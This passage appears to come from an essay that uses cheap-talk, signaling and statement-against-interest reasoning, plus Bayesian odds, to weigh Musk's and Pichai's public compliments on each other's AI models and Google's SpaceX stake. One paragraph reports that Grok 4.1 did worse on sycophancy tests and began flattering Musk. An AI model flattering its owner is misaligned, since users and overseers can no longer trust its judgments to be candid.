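Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, isn't committed to anything by it, and others would find it hard to check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can still carry. In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't and wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth. The listener knows about this bias and won't take precise claims at face value, so the speaker can convey only vague ones.

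Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the speaker always wants the listener to overestimate it by 0.1. In the model's standard version, the listener can learn at most whether the quality is above or below 0.3. If the speaker wants the listener to overestimate it by 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing.

"Congrats" and "Impressive" are vague in this way. When Musk talks about Google, his bias could run either way, because he gains if people think less of Gemini, but good manners call for praise. When he talks about Grok, he has every reason to make it sound better. "Grok is a straight shooter" is therefore the less credible of the two remarks on 13 November.

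A costly signal can convey more if it costs an honest person less than a bluffer. Michael Spence showed this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. In his model, employers can't tell applicants whose work will be worth 2 from those whose work will be worth 1. Each unit of education costs a strong applicant 0.5 and a weak one 1.

If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, a strong applicant who studies that much ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the lower wage of 1. A weak applicant who did the same would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they are better off taking the lower wage. Employers can then identify strong applicants by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

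Posting a compliment on X is equally easy whether or not the author means it. Musk would have given stronger evidence of sincerity if he had told programmers to use Carbon instead of Grok for difficult work, since his company would have lost sales. Pichai could have given such evidence by putting Grok's summary, including its faults, on the page where Google sells its models. Nothing suggests that either of them did anything like this.

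### Statements against interest

Courts have long had a related rule for deciding when to believe someone they can't question. In *Higham v Ridgway* (1808), an English court accepted a dead midwife's account book as evidence of a child's date of birth. The entry for the delivery included a note that the family had paid the bill. The midwife had no reason to record a false payment, so the court trusted the entry, including the date. Rule 804(b)(3) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence similarly allows statements so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would make them only if they were true.

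Ordinary readers reason the same way. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published an experiment in which people read the views of a convicted criminal. He was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less.

Musk's admission about Anthropic comes closest to this standard. It could have put off customers and investors, and it matched his reported statement to Cursor's staff in August that his AI company had fallen behind. "Impressive" goes only slightly against his interest, because a person can admire Carbon and still think Grok is the better buy.

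Pichai's compliment went against his interest only if Grok had listed weaknesses in Google's models. By calling such a list candid, he would have more or less confirmed it. Since few people are better placed to know, that would be good evidence that the criticisms were fair.

Musk's reply was in his interest either way, but he doesn't always praise Grok. He has publicly called it too compliant and accused it of "parroting legacy media", so "straight shooter" at least shows that he had no complaint about this answer. But a candid chatbot might well give some of the answers he has complained about.

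### What one compliment is worth

The earlier calculation about Grok's candour also applies to compliments. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Musk compliments 90% of Google's strong launches and 80% of its ordinary ones. His compliment then multiplies the odds that a launch is strong by only 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125, so a reader who gave the launch a 50% chance of being strong would raise that to about 53%.

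With these numbers, the reader would learn more from Musk's silence than from his praise. He would ignore 10% of strong launches and 20% of ordinary ones, so his silence would halve the odds that a launch was strong and lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 33%. Praise would be far more informative from an executive who rarely complimented competitors. If that executive praised 60% of strong launches and only 5% of ordinary ones, each compliment would multiply the odds by 12 and raise the estimate from 50% to 92%.

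Musk praised Neon twice, but the second compliment adds little evidence. If the two were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 1.27, giving an estimate of 56%. They were probably not independent, since someone who has just called a model impressive is likely to be polite about it again ten days later.

News coverage can't show how often Musk praises Google's models, because reporters write stories when he compliments Google and not when he says nothing. The coverage includes no compliment on Argon or Hydrogen, but he may have praised them without anyone reporting it. The question hardly matters for Carbon and Neon, because outside testers had already ranked Carbon first and Neon third when each came out. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported Neon's ranking a day after its release. A reader who knew those results would have learned almost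 nothing more from the word "impressive".

Pichai's compliments to Musk are also weak evidence of candour. He congratulated Musk on Grok 4.1, the version that did worse on its maker's sycophancy tests and soon began to flatter Musk. He may not have known about the test results, and he was probably thinking of other improvements. Still, compliments do little to help others tell a flattering chatbot from a candid one if the person giving them would praise both about equally often. Pichai's remark of 13 November probably deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it was more specific than a launch-day "congrats" and concerned one answer on a subject he knew well.

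### Google's stake in SpaceX

Google and SpaceX compete in AI, but Google also owns part of SpaceX. It invested $900 million in the company in 2015 and held 6.11% at the end of 2025, according to an Alaska filing reported in Bloomberg's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). When SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, Google became a part-owner of the company that makes Grok.

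The merger may have reduced Google's percentage stake in SpaceX. Digital Today estimated that if SpaceX reached a value of $2 trillion, the stake would be worth about $100 billion, or around 5% of the company, compared with $122 billion without the reduction.

SpaceX went public in June 2026 in an $86 billion offering. Alphabet valued Google's SpaceX shares at $94.1 billion in its next quarterly filing, according to The Next Web's *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares after the IPO*. That was more than 100 times the original investment and nearly four times the quarterly revenue of Google's cloud business. A Reuters analysis in The Express Tribune's *Alphabet's SpaceX bet grows to $94b* (2026) found that Alphabet was by far the largest institutional shareholder. Musk owned 48.4%, according to Entrepreneur India's *Alphabet’s SpaceX Investment Grows Hits USD 94 Bn*.

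Every $1 change in SpaceX's share price changes the value of Google's stake by about half a billion dollars. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund held 154.1 million SpaceX shares worth $26.3 billion at the end of June, or about $171 each. At that price, Google's stake came to roughly 550 million shares, which would have been worth about $74 billion at the offering price of $135.

By August the price had fallen from its June level but was still above $135. Google could not sell most of its shares for months after the offering, so it probably still had a large stake on 13 November, though the filings don't give the stake's value on that day. The Next Web also reported that Google had recently made a large computing deal with SpaceX.

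Even with these ties, Google loses money when Grok takes customers from Gemini. Suppose those customers would have brought Google $100 in profit, and SpaceX earns that $100 instead. Google's 5% share of SpaceX's gain is worth $5, so Google is $95 worse off. Pichai's praise for Grok therefore went slightly against Google's interest as a seller of AI.

The shareholding and the business they do together give both executives something to lose from a public feud. But Pichai and Musk would have that reason to be civil whatever they privately thought of each other's models. These ties don't explain why either of them posted on 13 November. Grok is also only one part of a company that launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

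### Courtesy, publicity, humor or approval

Courtesy explains most of these exchanges. The replies are short and friendly, they usually follow a launch, and the recipient often responds with thanks or a folded-hands emoji. Other executives do the same. When Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "Congrats to Google on Gemini 3! Looks like a great model." Fortune (2025) also reported that when a podcast host asked Pichai about Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella, he called them "phenomenal people" and said, "I respect all of them."

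The compliments also produced publicity. News outlets in several languages wrote articles about one or two words from Musk, and most of them described the Google model he was replying to. Musk gains as well, because the exchanges take place on his network. On 13 November, he gained a statement from Google's chief executive that supported Grok's main selling point, and his reply drew attention to it. However, such posts bring publicity even when the people writing them are merely being polite. The exchange about Grok's summary seems to have attracted much less coverage than the one about Carbon.

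Pichai may have been joking when he thanked a competitor's chatbot for listing his products' faults and called it a "straight shooter", a folksy description of a computer program. Without the posts, though, any reading of his tone is a guess. Even with the full text in front of them, readers debated whether Musk's "Congrats" on Gemini 3 was respectful or sarcastic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks Silence On Google's New Gemini 3 AI*.

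The praise could still be sincere, and Musk's record offers some support for that. In May 2025 he wrote "It is awesome. Nice work." about Veo 3, Google's video generator, but he had earlier accused Gemini of bias, as Benzinga reported. Someone who admires some of a competitor's products and criticizes others is doing more than being polite, so the true multiplier for his compliments is probably higher than 1.125.

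Pichai's praise is harder to judge because the reported exchanges contain no criticism of Grok from him. He presumably ignores most of what chatbots write about Google, but he chose to single out Grok's summary. Most likely he thought it was a good answer, or at least one he was happy for more people to read.
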